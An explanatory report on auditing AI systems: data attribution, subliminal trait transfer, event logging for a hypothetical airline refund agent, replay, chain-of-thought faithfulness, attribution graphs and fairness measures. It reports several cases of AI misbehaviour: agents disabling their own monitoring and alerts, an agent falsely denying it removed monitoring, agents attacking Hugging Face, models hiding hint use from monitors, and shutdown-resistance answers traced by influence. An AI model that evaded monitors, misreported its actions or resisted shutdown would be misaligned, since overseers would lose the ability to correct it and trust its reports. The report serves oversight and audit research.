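Even with a perfect record, it may be hard to tell what went wrong. Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning & Software Engineering*, warned that engineers may not know whether a fault comes from the model or from its data set. The surest test of whether some documents caused a behaviour is to train the model again without them. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats this as the true definition of influence, but as impractical in most settings. Frontier developers will not repeat a training run to test one document, and their data sets contain several billion.

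Influence functions, a method that statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the effect without retraining. Suppose the training program gave one example, z, slightly more weight. The estimated change in some output f, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, is proportional to

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for all the model's weights. ∇L(z, θ) measures how the loss on the example changes as each weight changes, and training on the example moves the weights in the direction opposite to ∇L(z, θ). ∇f(θ) measures how the output changes as each weight changes. H is the Hessian, a table of numbers that describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction.

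The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts the example's push into how far the weights would move. A small push moves the weights a long way where the loss is nearly flat, but much less where it curves sharply, because there the rest of the data holds them in place. Dividing the influence by the number of training examples gives the estimated effect of adding one more copy of z.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the training example's gradient is (1, 1) and the output's gradient is (−2, −1). Ignoring curvature gives an influence of 2 + 1 = 3, with two thirds of it from the first weight. But if the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, the influence is 2/10 + 1/0.1 = 10.2, and 98% of it comes from the second weight. Ignoring curvature can therefore put the wrong documents at the top of a list ranked by influence.

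The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights, for which the full Hessian would hold about 2.7 × 10²¹ numbers. No computer could store that, let alone invert it. The paper used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and describes each with two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, this reduces 10¹⁶ numbers to about 200 million. A final correction adjusts the curvature to fit the observed gradients better.

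The formula also assumes that training reached the lowest point of the loss, but developers usually stop before that. Grosse and colleagues modified the Hessian so that the calculation still works, but the result then estimates how the finished model would shift if it had to stay close to its current weights. That can differ a lot from how a new training run would turn out.

They then looked for the training text that most influenced an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the top results only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer. In the 52-billion-weight model, the top result was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer doesn't want its crew to leave, and another top result described a man close to death in a desert. Influence was spread over many documents, so no single document accounted for the answer.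 The calculation covered pretraining but not the assistant's fine-tuning, and the search covered only part of the pretraining data.

These results could be wrong even though they look sensible. Sindlinger and colleagues ran a controlled test on small models. They removed every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, trained one model with those sentences and one without, and kept the cases in which only the first model learned the pattern or fact. In those cases, the influence scores should point to the removed sentences.

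On average they did, but the results varied by target. At best, 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the target when it was a pattern like "there are few cars". The figure was 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", which a plain keyword search found every time. For facts, it was 35% in one collection of texts and 26% in Wikipedia. Many of the other top results were indirectly relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" when the target sentence was "the boy hurt himself". The ranking also compared a right sentence with a wrong one, so someone had to know the answer already.

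Based on the paper's percentages, the model trained on all of Wikipedia had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts that the text supported well. When the team removed sentences naming both parts of a fact, and for rarer names, sentences mentioning either part, the model lost only 261 of those facts. The filter may have missed some sentences, and the test was multiple-choice, so a model could reach some answers by elimination. Still, a model can apparently keep an ability after its developer deletes the documents that most obviously taught it.

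An auditor would also want influence scores to stay the same when the calculation is repeated, but *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that repeating an EK-FAC calculation with identical settings sometimes gives different results. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken scores could lead to unfair payments to authors or unwarranted blame. Influence scores are not good enough to decide who is responsible, but they can suggest where a developer should look, and a retraining experiment on a small model can then test the suggestion.

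### Matching text

OLMoTrace searches for copied text instead of using gradients. Liu and colleagues sorted every position in OLMo's training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so that the program can look up a phrase without scanning trillions of tokens. The program finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps those made of rarer words, and displays up to ten matching documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

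For example, a user can see that a phrase about Seattle's Space Needle and the 1962 World's Fair appears in the data, then open the original web page and judge whether to trust it. Liu and colleagues say plainly that the match does not show that the page caused the answer. The model might have produced the same phrase without that page, and a document that did shape the answer may share no phrase with it.

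The search can miss matches after small changes of wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did poorly on stretches of code longer than 15 tokens after variables were renamed. Matches can also cluster outside the decision, which is the part of an answer an auditor would want to explain. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced an OLMo model's responses to moral questions, 86% of the matching text was in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its decisions. The low share for decisions is unsurprising, since they are presumably short.

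### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from data with no visible sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in four steps:

1. They instructed one copy of a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
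2. They discarded every reply that contained anything except such numbers and separators, and kept 10,000.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, the student, on those replies, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

The model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Both the training and the test that followed used the model's default prompt.

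The effect depends heavily on context. One student model, trained under a prompt that began "You are ChatGPT", mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time when the researchers tested it under that prompt, but only 0.9% of the time under the default prompt, which correctly identifies it as Qwen. A developer who tested it only with the default prompt would have concluded that it had no unusual tendency to mention wolves.

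Cloud and colleagues saw the effect when teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when their starting weights differed. They argued mathematically that, with shared starting weights, training the student on the teacher's output tends to move it in the same direction as the teacher, whatever the output is about. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activations. The student learns a similar vector from the teacher's replies. A different model represents cats differently, so the same replies should not produce the same preference.

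Tang and colleagues have since shown that a shared base model is not strictly necessary, although it helps a great deal. They compared students of biased teachers with control students, which had trained on numbers from an unbiased model. Their main comparisons used Pythia, a family of small open models:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
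| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row is well above chance. The typical gain between unrelated models is small, and the largest gains in Pythia often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. But sharing a model did not consistently help when the student wrote the text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Developers increasingly use this method in post-training, and in one version the preference spread in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

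Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the weights, because the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found it in a model with 160 million weights, all of which they trained. Most of these experiments involve small models and harmless preferences, so dangerous traits may not spread as easily through a frontier developer's data.

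The effect can also occur without text from a teacher. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained student models only on the students' own answers, which another model scored. They found that a hidden trait of the grader could pass to the student through the scores alone, which is a strong reason to include graders in the record.

Training on numbers may change a model's preferences even when no teacher model generated them. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned models on truly random numbers. They used influence estimates to choose which numbers to leave out of the loss, and this changed the model's stated favourite animal. An auditor who opened the data file would see only random numbers, because the cause is in the code that decides which ones count towards the loss. Claude wrote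 the study's code and ran the experiments.

### What inspecting the data can establish

An inspector can prove that the training data contains something, such as a pirated book, a patient's records or the answers to a benchmark, but this shows only that the model could have learned it. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model had learned about a fifth of the 3,221 facts, although at least ten sentences supported each one.

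Proving that a model did not learn something is much harder. Removing every mention of wolves from the training data does not guarantee that the model will have no preference for wolves. Statistical checks can sometimes find what a reader would miss. Tang and colleagues generated new lists that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared, and these still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia models. Comparing number frequencies with those of an unbiased teacher might therefore have exposed the problem in Pythia, though in OLMo models the lists passed on only 5% to 36% of the preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from the changes to the student's weights, without examining the training data.

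Testing the finished model is still necessary, but the tester has to guess what to look for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student model may pick up a trait related to the teacher's rather than the same trait, so a test for the original trait can miss it.

A record of which models wrote and graded the data would narrow the search. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studied chains of models, each trained on the previous one's output, and found that a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly in later models. If a developer discovers a fault in a model that has already written training data for others, they can use the record to identify every descendant that needs testing, even if nobody can find the fault in the data itself.

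## Reconstructing what a system did and why

A training record describes how a model was trained. When a deployed system does something wrong, someone also has to reconstruct what happened. Suppose an airline's AI customer-service agent refunds a passenger $640 when her ticket entitled her to only $40 in taxes, and the finance team notices two weeks later. The team will want to know what the agent did, whether it would do the same again, and why it chose $640.

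### What happened

An event log can settle what the agent did. It is a time-stamped record that software writes while the agent works. To be useful here, it needs these fields:

| Field | Contents in the refund case |
|---|---|
| Versions and settings | The exact model, the airline's instructions to it, the tool definitions and the sampling settings |
| Inputs | Every message from the passenger, and the booking data that software added |
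| Retrieved documents | The search query and the full text of each policy it returned |
| Model output | The written reasoning, if the developer provides it, and each reply |
| Tool calls | Each call with its arguments, result and time, including the $640 payment |
| Permissions | The account the agent used and the most it could pay out |
| Approvals | Who approved the refund and what they saw, or that nobody had to |
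| Identifiers | The request and response numbers that the model's developer assigned |

Suppose the log shows that the passenger mentioned a funeral and that the agent's search returned two policies. The current policy refunds only taxes. The old policy, which the airline had replaced a month earlier, refunded the whole fare after a death in the family. The agent could pay up to $1,000 without asking anyone. The team has now found two faults outside the model: an old policy in the search index and a generous spending limit.

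The log has to include the text of each policy because a link may lead to a newer version by the time someone checks it. A general model name has the same problem because the developer can later attach it to new weights. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build on its models, tells them to preserve request and response IDs, tool calls and application records when OpenAI's monitoring stops an agent.

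Text is cheap to store. A long conversation of 50,000 tokens takes up about 200 kilobytes, so an airline with 100,000 such conversations a day would produce about 7.3 terabytes a year. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical cloud price, storing a full year of logs costs about $150 a month. An agent usually resends the whole conversation with every model call, so saving each of 47 requests in full would take roughly 24 times the space. Agents that work from screenshots also need far more storage.

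Privacy is the more serious problem. The log contains the passenger's name, her travel plans and a death in her family, and anyone who breaks into it can read similar details about every other passenger. European data-protection law requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary, while the AI Act will require logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. The airline could keep records of versions, payments and approvals for years, but encrypt the conversations and delete them after some months. It could then still show what it paid but not replay the decision.

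The agent also must not be able to turn off the log. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its coding agents had disabled automatic alerts to the security team. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent suppressed the alerts because it had earlier been told not to send messages during a Slack search. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring turned off. The airline's payment system should therefore write its own record of each refund and store it where the agent cannot access it.

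Someone also has to read the records in time. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published a technical reconstruction of the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Even fast monitoring can be too late to stop a payment. OpenAI warns that its monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before an alert arrives, and stopping the agent does not undo the action.

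### Whether anyone can replay it

The team might send the same conversation to the same model and expect the same refund. Language models normally choose each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities they calculate. Engineers can turn off this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. This should make the answers identical, but they often still differ.

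The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different results when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

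*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025, showed that hardware is mostly not the reason a language model can give different outputs for the same input. Many engineers blame the hardware because they think a graphics chip adds numbers in whatever order its cores finish. But when the company multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on one chip, it got exactly the same result each time.

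To save time, a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies with the number of requests. In a large batch, each core can work through a whole sum by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts. This changes the order of the additions. The airline's result therefore depends on how busy the server was, which the airline can neither see nor control.

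These differences are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two tokens with almost equal probabilities. The model then predicts every later token from different text. Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The most common answer appeared only 78 times, so two runs would match word for word less than 8% of the time.

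The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines rewrote the model's three operations that involve long sums. One of them is attention, which combines information from earlier tokens. The usual software might divide 1,000 items into four groups of 250 when the server is quiet and into a different number of groups when it is busy. The new version always uses groups of 256, with any remainder in a smaller group. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

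Deterministic processing is slower. A smaller model on one chip needed 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention code. The improved version still took about 60% longer than the standard software, although Thinking Machines attributes much of the slowdown to unoptimised code. A provider could offer the slower mode only for decisions that somebody may need to replay, such as payments. A different chip or software version can still change the results, so the provider would have to keep the old server software as well as the old weights.

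The team often doesn't need an exact replay, because it cares about the refund and not the wording of the apology. It can rerun the decision 100 times, using the logged tool results in place of the live booking system. Suppose the agent pays $640 in 61 of those runs. The team then deletes the old policy from the input and reruns the decision another 100 times, and the agent never pays $640. The old policy was clearly a cause, and without it the true rate of wrong refunds in this case is probably below 3%. The team has found what to fix without looking inside the model.

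Rerunning the agent does not show why it followed the old policy when it also had the current one. The reason matters if the same weakness could make the agent misread a baggage rule or a contract.

### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the refund agent wrote "the bereavement policy allows a full refund", the team might accept that as the explanation. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it mentions what influenced the answer, and they test this much as the airline tested its policy. They ask a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

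Chen and colleagues ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

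Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and size explained little of the difference. The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

| Hint | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% |
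| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| "The automatic grader expects this answer" | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| "Unauthorised access to the answer key gave this answer" | 3,232 | 79.4% |

These figures are less precise than they look. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the earlier study, probably because Young used blunter hints and a looser standard of acknowledgement. The model may also have changed between the studies. Scores also depend on the grading method. One method put Qwen3.5-27B at 68.3% and another at 98.9%. Each question had only one run without a hint, and answers can vary even at temperature zero. Some answers may therefore have changed by chance rather than because of the hint, in which case the model had no influence to acknowledge. This would distort the first row most, because that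 hint changed the fewest answers.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks, without artificial planted hints. Models sometimes gave the same answer to two opposite questions and justified it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not perfectly so.

Logging only the final answers loses much of this evidence. In a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93.0% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. Companies that sell closed models often show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so the airline may have to ask the developer for the original.

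The newest models may leave less reasoning to examine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model reads Astra's reasoning to determine, for instance, whether a hint influenced the answer. The second model succeeded less often with Astra than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and sometimes empty. In one test, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's medical answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that appeared independent of that opinion. However, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did.

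Astra can also change how it writes its reasoning when instructed. OpenAI gave models instructions such as to alternate between capital and small letters. In reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 16.1% of cases and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. When testers told Astra to think about anything except the question, it described a sunlit desk with a ceramic mug and still answered correctly. So for an easy question, the written reasoning can be unrelated to how the model found the answer.

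*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accordingly calls for auditing techniques that go beyond reading the reasoning. Reading it is still worthwhile, because in OpenAI's tests, monitors that could see the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions, and most of Astra's deficit disappeared when it reasoned at length. If the refund agent's reasoning cites the old policy, the team has a good lead, but if it cites only the passenger's loss, the team still can't rule out that the old policy played a part.

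### Attribution graphs

Researchers can also look for the cause in the network's internal activity. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so their activity does not directly show the cause. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by building a substitute for its neurons. The substitute uses 30 million "features", trained to reproduce the neurons' output with only a few features active at a time. Many of these features each respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas.

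An attribution graph shows which features contributed to one step of the output. Each feature is a point, and each arrow between two features has a weight, which *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) defines as

contribution = activity of the source feature × its influence on the target

If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and an influence of 0.5 on a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to that feature. Researchers remove the weak arrows from the graph, group similar features and read what remains as a chain of steps.

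Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. A weaker path also ran directly from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the team tested its account on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

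This kind of experiment gives better evidence of a cause than written reasoning does, and it can expose false reasoning. In one case, the graph showed the model working backwards from an answer someone had suggested to invent an intermediate result that would lead to it. The 2026 paper on unfaithful reasoning builds on this idea, using graphs of selected reasoning steps to detect mismatches automatically.

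But the method would probably fail on the refund conversation. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained person needs one or two hours to understand a graph, and more to check it. Their examples are mostly short prompts, while the refund conversation may run to tens of thousands of tokens. The graphs also take the model's attention as given, so they would not explain why it used the old policy instead of the current one, which is what the airline wants to know.

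Automation will reduce the labour. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that groups the features and describes them without human help. The system found groups of features that made Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, give harmful advice in response to a particular attack. Automation does not help with the prompts for which no clear graph exists. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing wrong with a model using their method would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe.

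Any such analysis also depends on the log and on replay. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers per layer produces about two megabytes of internal activity per token, or 100 gigabytes for the refund conversation, so nobody will store it routinely. An investigator would instead replay the logged text through the same weights, which reproduces the activity with only small rounding differences. If the model is closed, the airline has to rely on the developer to do this, and the developer can do it only for as long as it keeps the weights.

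### Asking the agent afterwards

The quickest method is to ask the agent why it paid $640. It will almost certainly give a fluent answer, but it bases that answer on the conversation so far, which another model could also read. It has no separate memory of the computation that led to the payment.

A system's account can be wrong even about what it did. In a second incident in OpenAI's October 2026 report, an agent migrating a program removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version. The agent later denied this to the user, and ABC News reports that OpenAI called the denial false. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in carrying out their instructions, but said it had no "satisfying explanation". Most of the models that the UK's AI Security Institute caught cheating also denied it.

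OpenAI could still establish that both agents had considered whether to preserve the monitoring and had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. It presumably learned this from their logged reasoning. An agent's later account may suggest what to check in the log, but the log is better evidence when the two disagree.

### Models that are interpretable by design

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can understand instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. She pointed out that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. A short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest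 about as accurately, and a defendant could check every step.

Rudin also disputed that understandable models have to be less accurate. She argued that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. She drew a hopeful conclusion from the same fact that worried D'Amour and colleagues, who found that equally accurate networks can behave differently in use.

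Her examples, as critics usually point out, are tables with meaningful columns, such as a person's age, whereas a foundation model works with raw text. Nobody has written a short list of rules for interpreting a passenger's email about a funeral, but the model that reads the email does not also have to choose the refund. The airline could use a foundation model to extract the fare type, the date and the reason for cancelling, and let ordinary code apply the current policy to them. The airline could easily check the extracted details against the email, and the rest would be arithmetic. This works wherever an organisation can write down its rules for a decision, as it can for many high-stakes decisions.

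Researchers are also trying to make language models themselves easier to understand. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion weights from Guide Labs. They first had software label more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts. They then trained the model to pass its results through a layer that represents those concepts just before it chooses a token. In simplified form, the score of a possible token y is

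score(y) = Σ cᵢ (vᵢ · w_y) + r · w_y

where cᵢ is the strength of concept i, vᵢ is the list of numbers that represents it, w_y belongs to the token, and r is whatever the labelled concepts do not cover. The sum is exact, so a user can see how much each concept added to the score. An engineer can also turn a concept down and change the output without retraining.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Across a thousandfold range of computing power, Madsen and colleagues found that the loss in performance stayed small and did not grow, while the concepts became clearer. If this continues at larger sizes, it removes the main excuse for opaque models. But Steerling-8B, with eight billion weights, is tiny by frontier standards, and only its last step is transparent. An ordinary large network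 still computes how strongly each concept applies, so a user could learn that "bereavement" raised the score of a full refund, but not why the network gave more weight to one policy than the other.

### Which duties the evidence could satisfy

Most official requirements ask for less than a full explanation of a model's choice:

| Evidence | Duties it could help to satisfy |
|---|---|
| Event log | Logging under Article 12 of the AI Act, the audits that the Pentagon's "traceable" principle calls for, and incident reports |
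| Replay and reruns | Corrective action under NSPM-11's "controllability", including proof that a fix worked |
| Written reasoning | Human oversight under Article 14, as a warning sign and alongside the log |
| Attribution graphs | NSPM-11's "steerability", which concerns internal behaviour, but so far only as research evidence |
| The agent's later account | None by itself |
| Explicit rules or an interpretable model | Duties to give a person the reasons for a decision |

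The airline could meet the duties in the first two rows with existing technology, as long as its supplier keeps old versions and agrees to help.

Duties to give reasons are the hardest to meet with a foundation model. American lenders must tell a rejected applicant the specific reasons for the refusal. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the main elements of certain high-risk decisions. A foundation model that rejects a loan application can also write a plausible letter citing the applicant's income, but the lender cannot reliably confirm that income was the reason. A lender that uses explicit rules can copy the reason from the rule that applied.

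## Equal performance across groups of people

A lender that can give a true reason for every refusal may still turn away more good applicants from one group than from another. Testers can measure such differences in several ways, and passing one measure may make it mathematically impossible for a system to pass another.

### What could be equal

Suppose a bank uses software to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. A flag on somebody who would have repaid is a false alarm, and a defaulter without a flag is a miss. The bank could require any of these to be the same in two groups:

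| Measure | What it compares between groups |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of all applicants the software judges correctly |
| False-alarm rate | The share of good borrowers it flags |
| Miss rate | The share of defaulters it fails to flag |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | The share of flags that are right |
| Calibration | The default rate among people with the same risk score |
| Statistical parity | The share of applicants it flags |

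Borrowers and loan officers care about different rows. A borrower who would repay wants a low false-alarm rate, because that is her chance of being wrongly refused. A loan officer deciding how much weight to give a flag needs to know the PPV, and needs it to be the same for every group of applicants.

### Why the measures conflict

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) connects three of these measures to the group's base rate p, which here is the share of applicants who would default:

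false-alarm rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − miss rate)

The formula follows from counting the false alarms. Out of N applicants, pN would default, and the software correctly flags pN × (1 − miss rate) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms, so the total number of false alarms is pN × (1 − miss rate) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the number of good borrowers, (1 − p)N, gives the formula.

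If two groups have the same PPV and the same miss rate, the only term that can differ is p/(1 − p). Their false-alarm rates must then differ whenever their base rates do. With a PPV of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2, the last two terms come to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. A base rate of 50% gives a false-alarm rate of 1 × 0.2 = 20%, and a base rate of 20% gives 0.25 × 0.2 = 5%. For 1,000 applicants in each group, the numbers are:

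| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Misses | 100 | 40 |
| False alarms | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 92% |

The software is four times as likely to flag a good borrower in group A as one in group B. The bank could raise group B's false-alarm rate to 20%, which would also bring accuracy to 80% in both groups. But the software would then wrongly flag 160 people in group B, and only half of its flags in that group would be correct.

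The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if flags are never wrong. It also shrinks as the software improves. With a PPV of 99% and a miss rate of 1%, the false-alarm rates fall to 1% and 0.25%. Good borrowers in group A are still four times as likely to be wrongly flagged, but far fewer of them are.

This arithmetic explains a dispute over COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending that Rudin criticised. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups, and both claims were correct. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With equal PPV and equal miss rates, those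 base rates alone would make the false-alarm rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for calibrated risk scores.

The base rates may be unfair, since official records count only the offences that the authorities detect. If police watch one group more closely, its recorded rate will be too high compared with the other group's, and a tool that matches the records will repeat the error.

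Chouldechova also shows how unequal error rates lead to unequal punishment. If a high-risk rating adds a year to a sentence, and the false-alarm rate is 20% for one group and 5% for another, people in the first group who would not have reoffended serve an average of 0.15 × 12 = 1.8 months more than those in the second. If the rating instead led to an offer of help, the same gap would benefit the first group. Anyone who requires equal performance therefore has to specify which measure they mean, and the choice should depend on what happens to people when the system is wrong.

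### Dialect

In most audits of language models, the tester changes only a cue to the person's group, such as a name, and checks whether the answer changes. This simpler measure doesn't require knowing base rates or correct answers, but it can't show which of two different answers was right.

An influential early audit, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), tested whether models judge people differently based on their dialect. It used 2,019 tweets in African American English, their translations into standard American English, and a further set of unmatched tweets. Twelve models, the newest of which was GPT-4, were asked to judge the writers in prompts that did not mention race. In hypothetical trials where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African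 American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. For defendants already guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of those who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the models produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant". Training with human feedback had improved the models' explicit statements about race but had no clear effect on their responses to dialect.

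Newer models still have the problem. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 35 pairs of short texts that differed in dialect but not content. All 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in African American English, by an average of 30.5 percentage points. The gap for "professional tone" was 77.4 points. The gaps may be smaller for ordinary writing, because Törnberg created the dialect texts by systematically adding grammatical features, and Hofmann and colleagues had found that more such features produce stronger stereotypes. Ratings of tone partly reflect formality, but that does not justify the lower intelligence ratings that 16 of the 19 models gave.

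The format of the question also affects dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate tweets on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias grew when the models saw both dialect versions of a tweet together, as they might when ranking job candidates. Fine-tuning a model to give both versions the same score reduced the bias for some traits, but not consistently in side-by-side comparisons.

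Dialect can affect what a model writes as well as how it judges people. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models all assigned a higher probability to a standard English continuation than to one in African American English, even when the preceding text was in African American English. When asked to choose between continuations, however, Gemma-3 matched the dialect 63.4% of the time, while Phi-4 did so 40.1% of the time.

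### Languages

A model can also treat everyone's request with equal respect and still serve some people badly because it is worse at their language. Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026), in *LoWAgent*, built six working websites, including a shop and a railway booking service, in five languages. The tasks and the underlying databases were the same in each version, so any difference in success comes from the language. The table shows success in English and the change in percentage points for the other four:

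| Model | English | Bengali | Hindi | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | −3.7 | −1.5 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | −7.3 | −6.6 | −9.3 | −16.6 |
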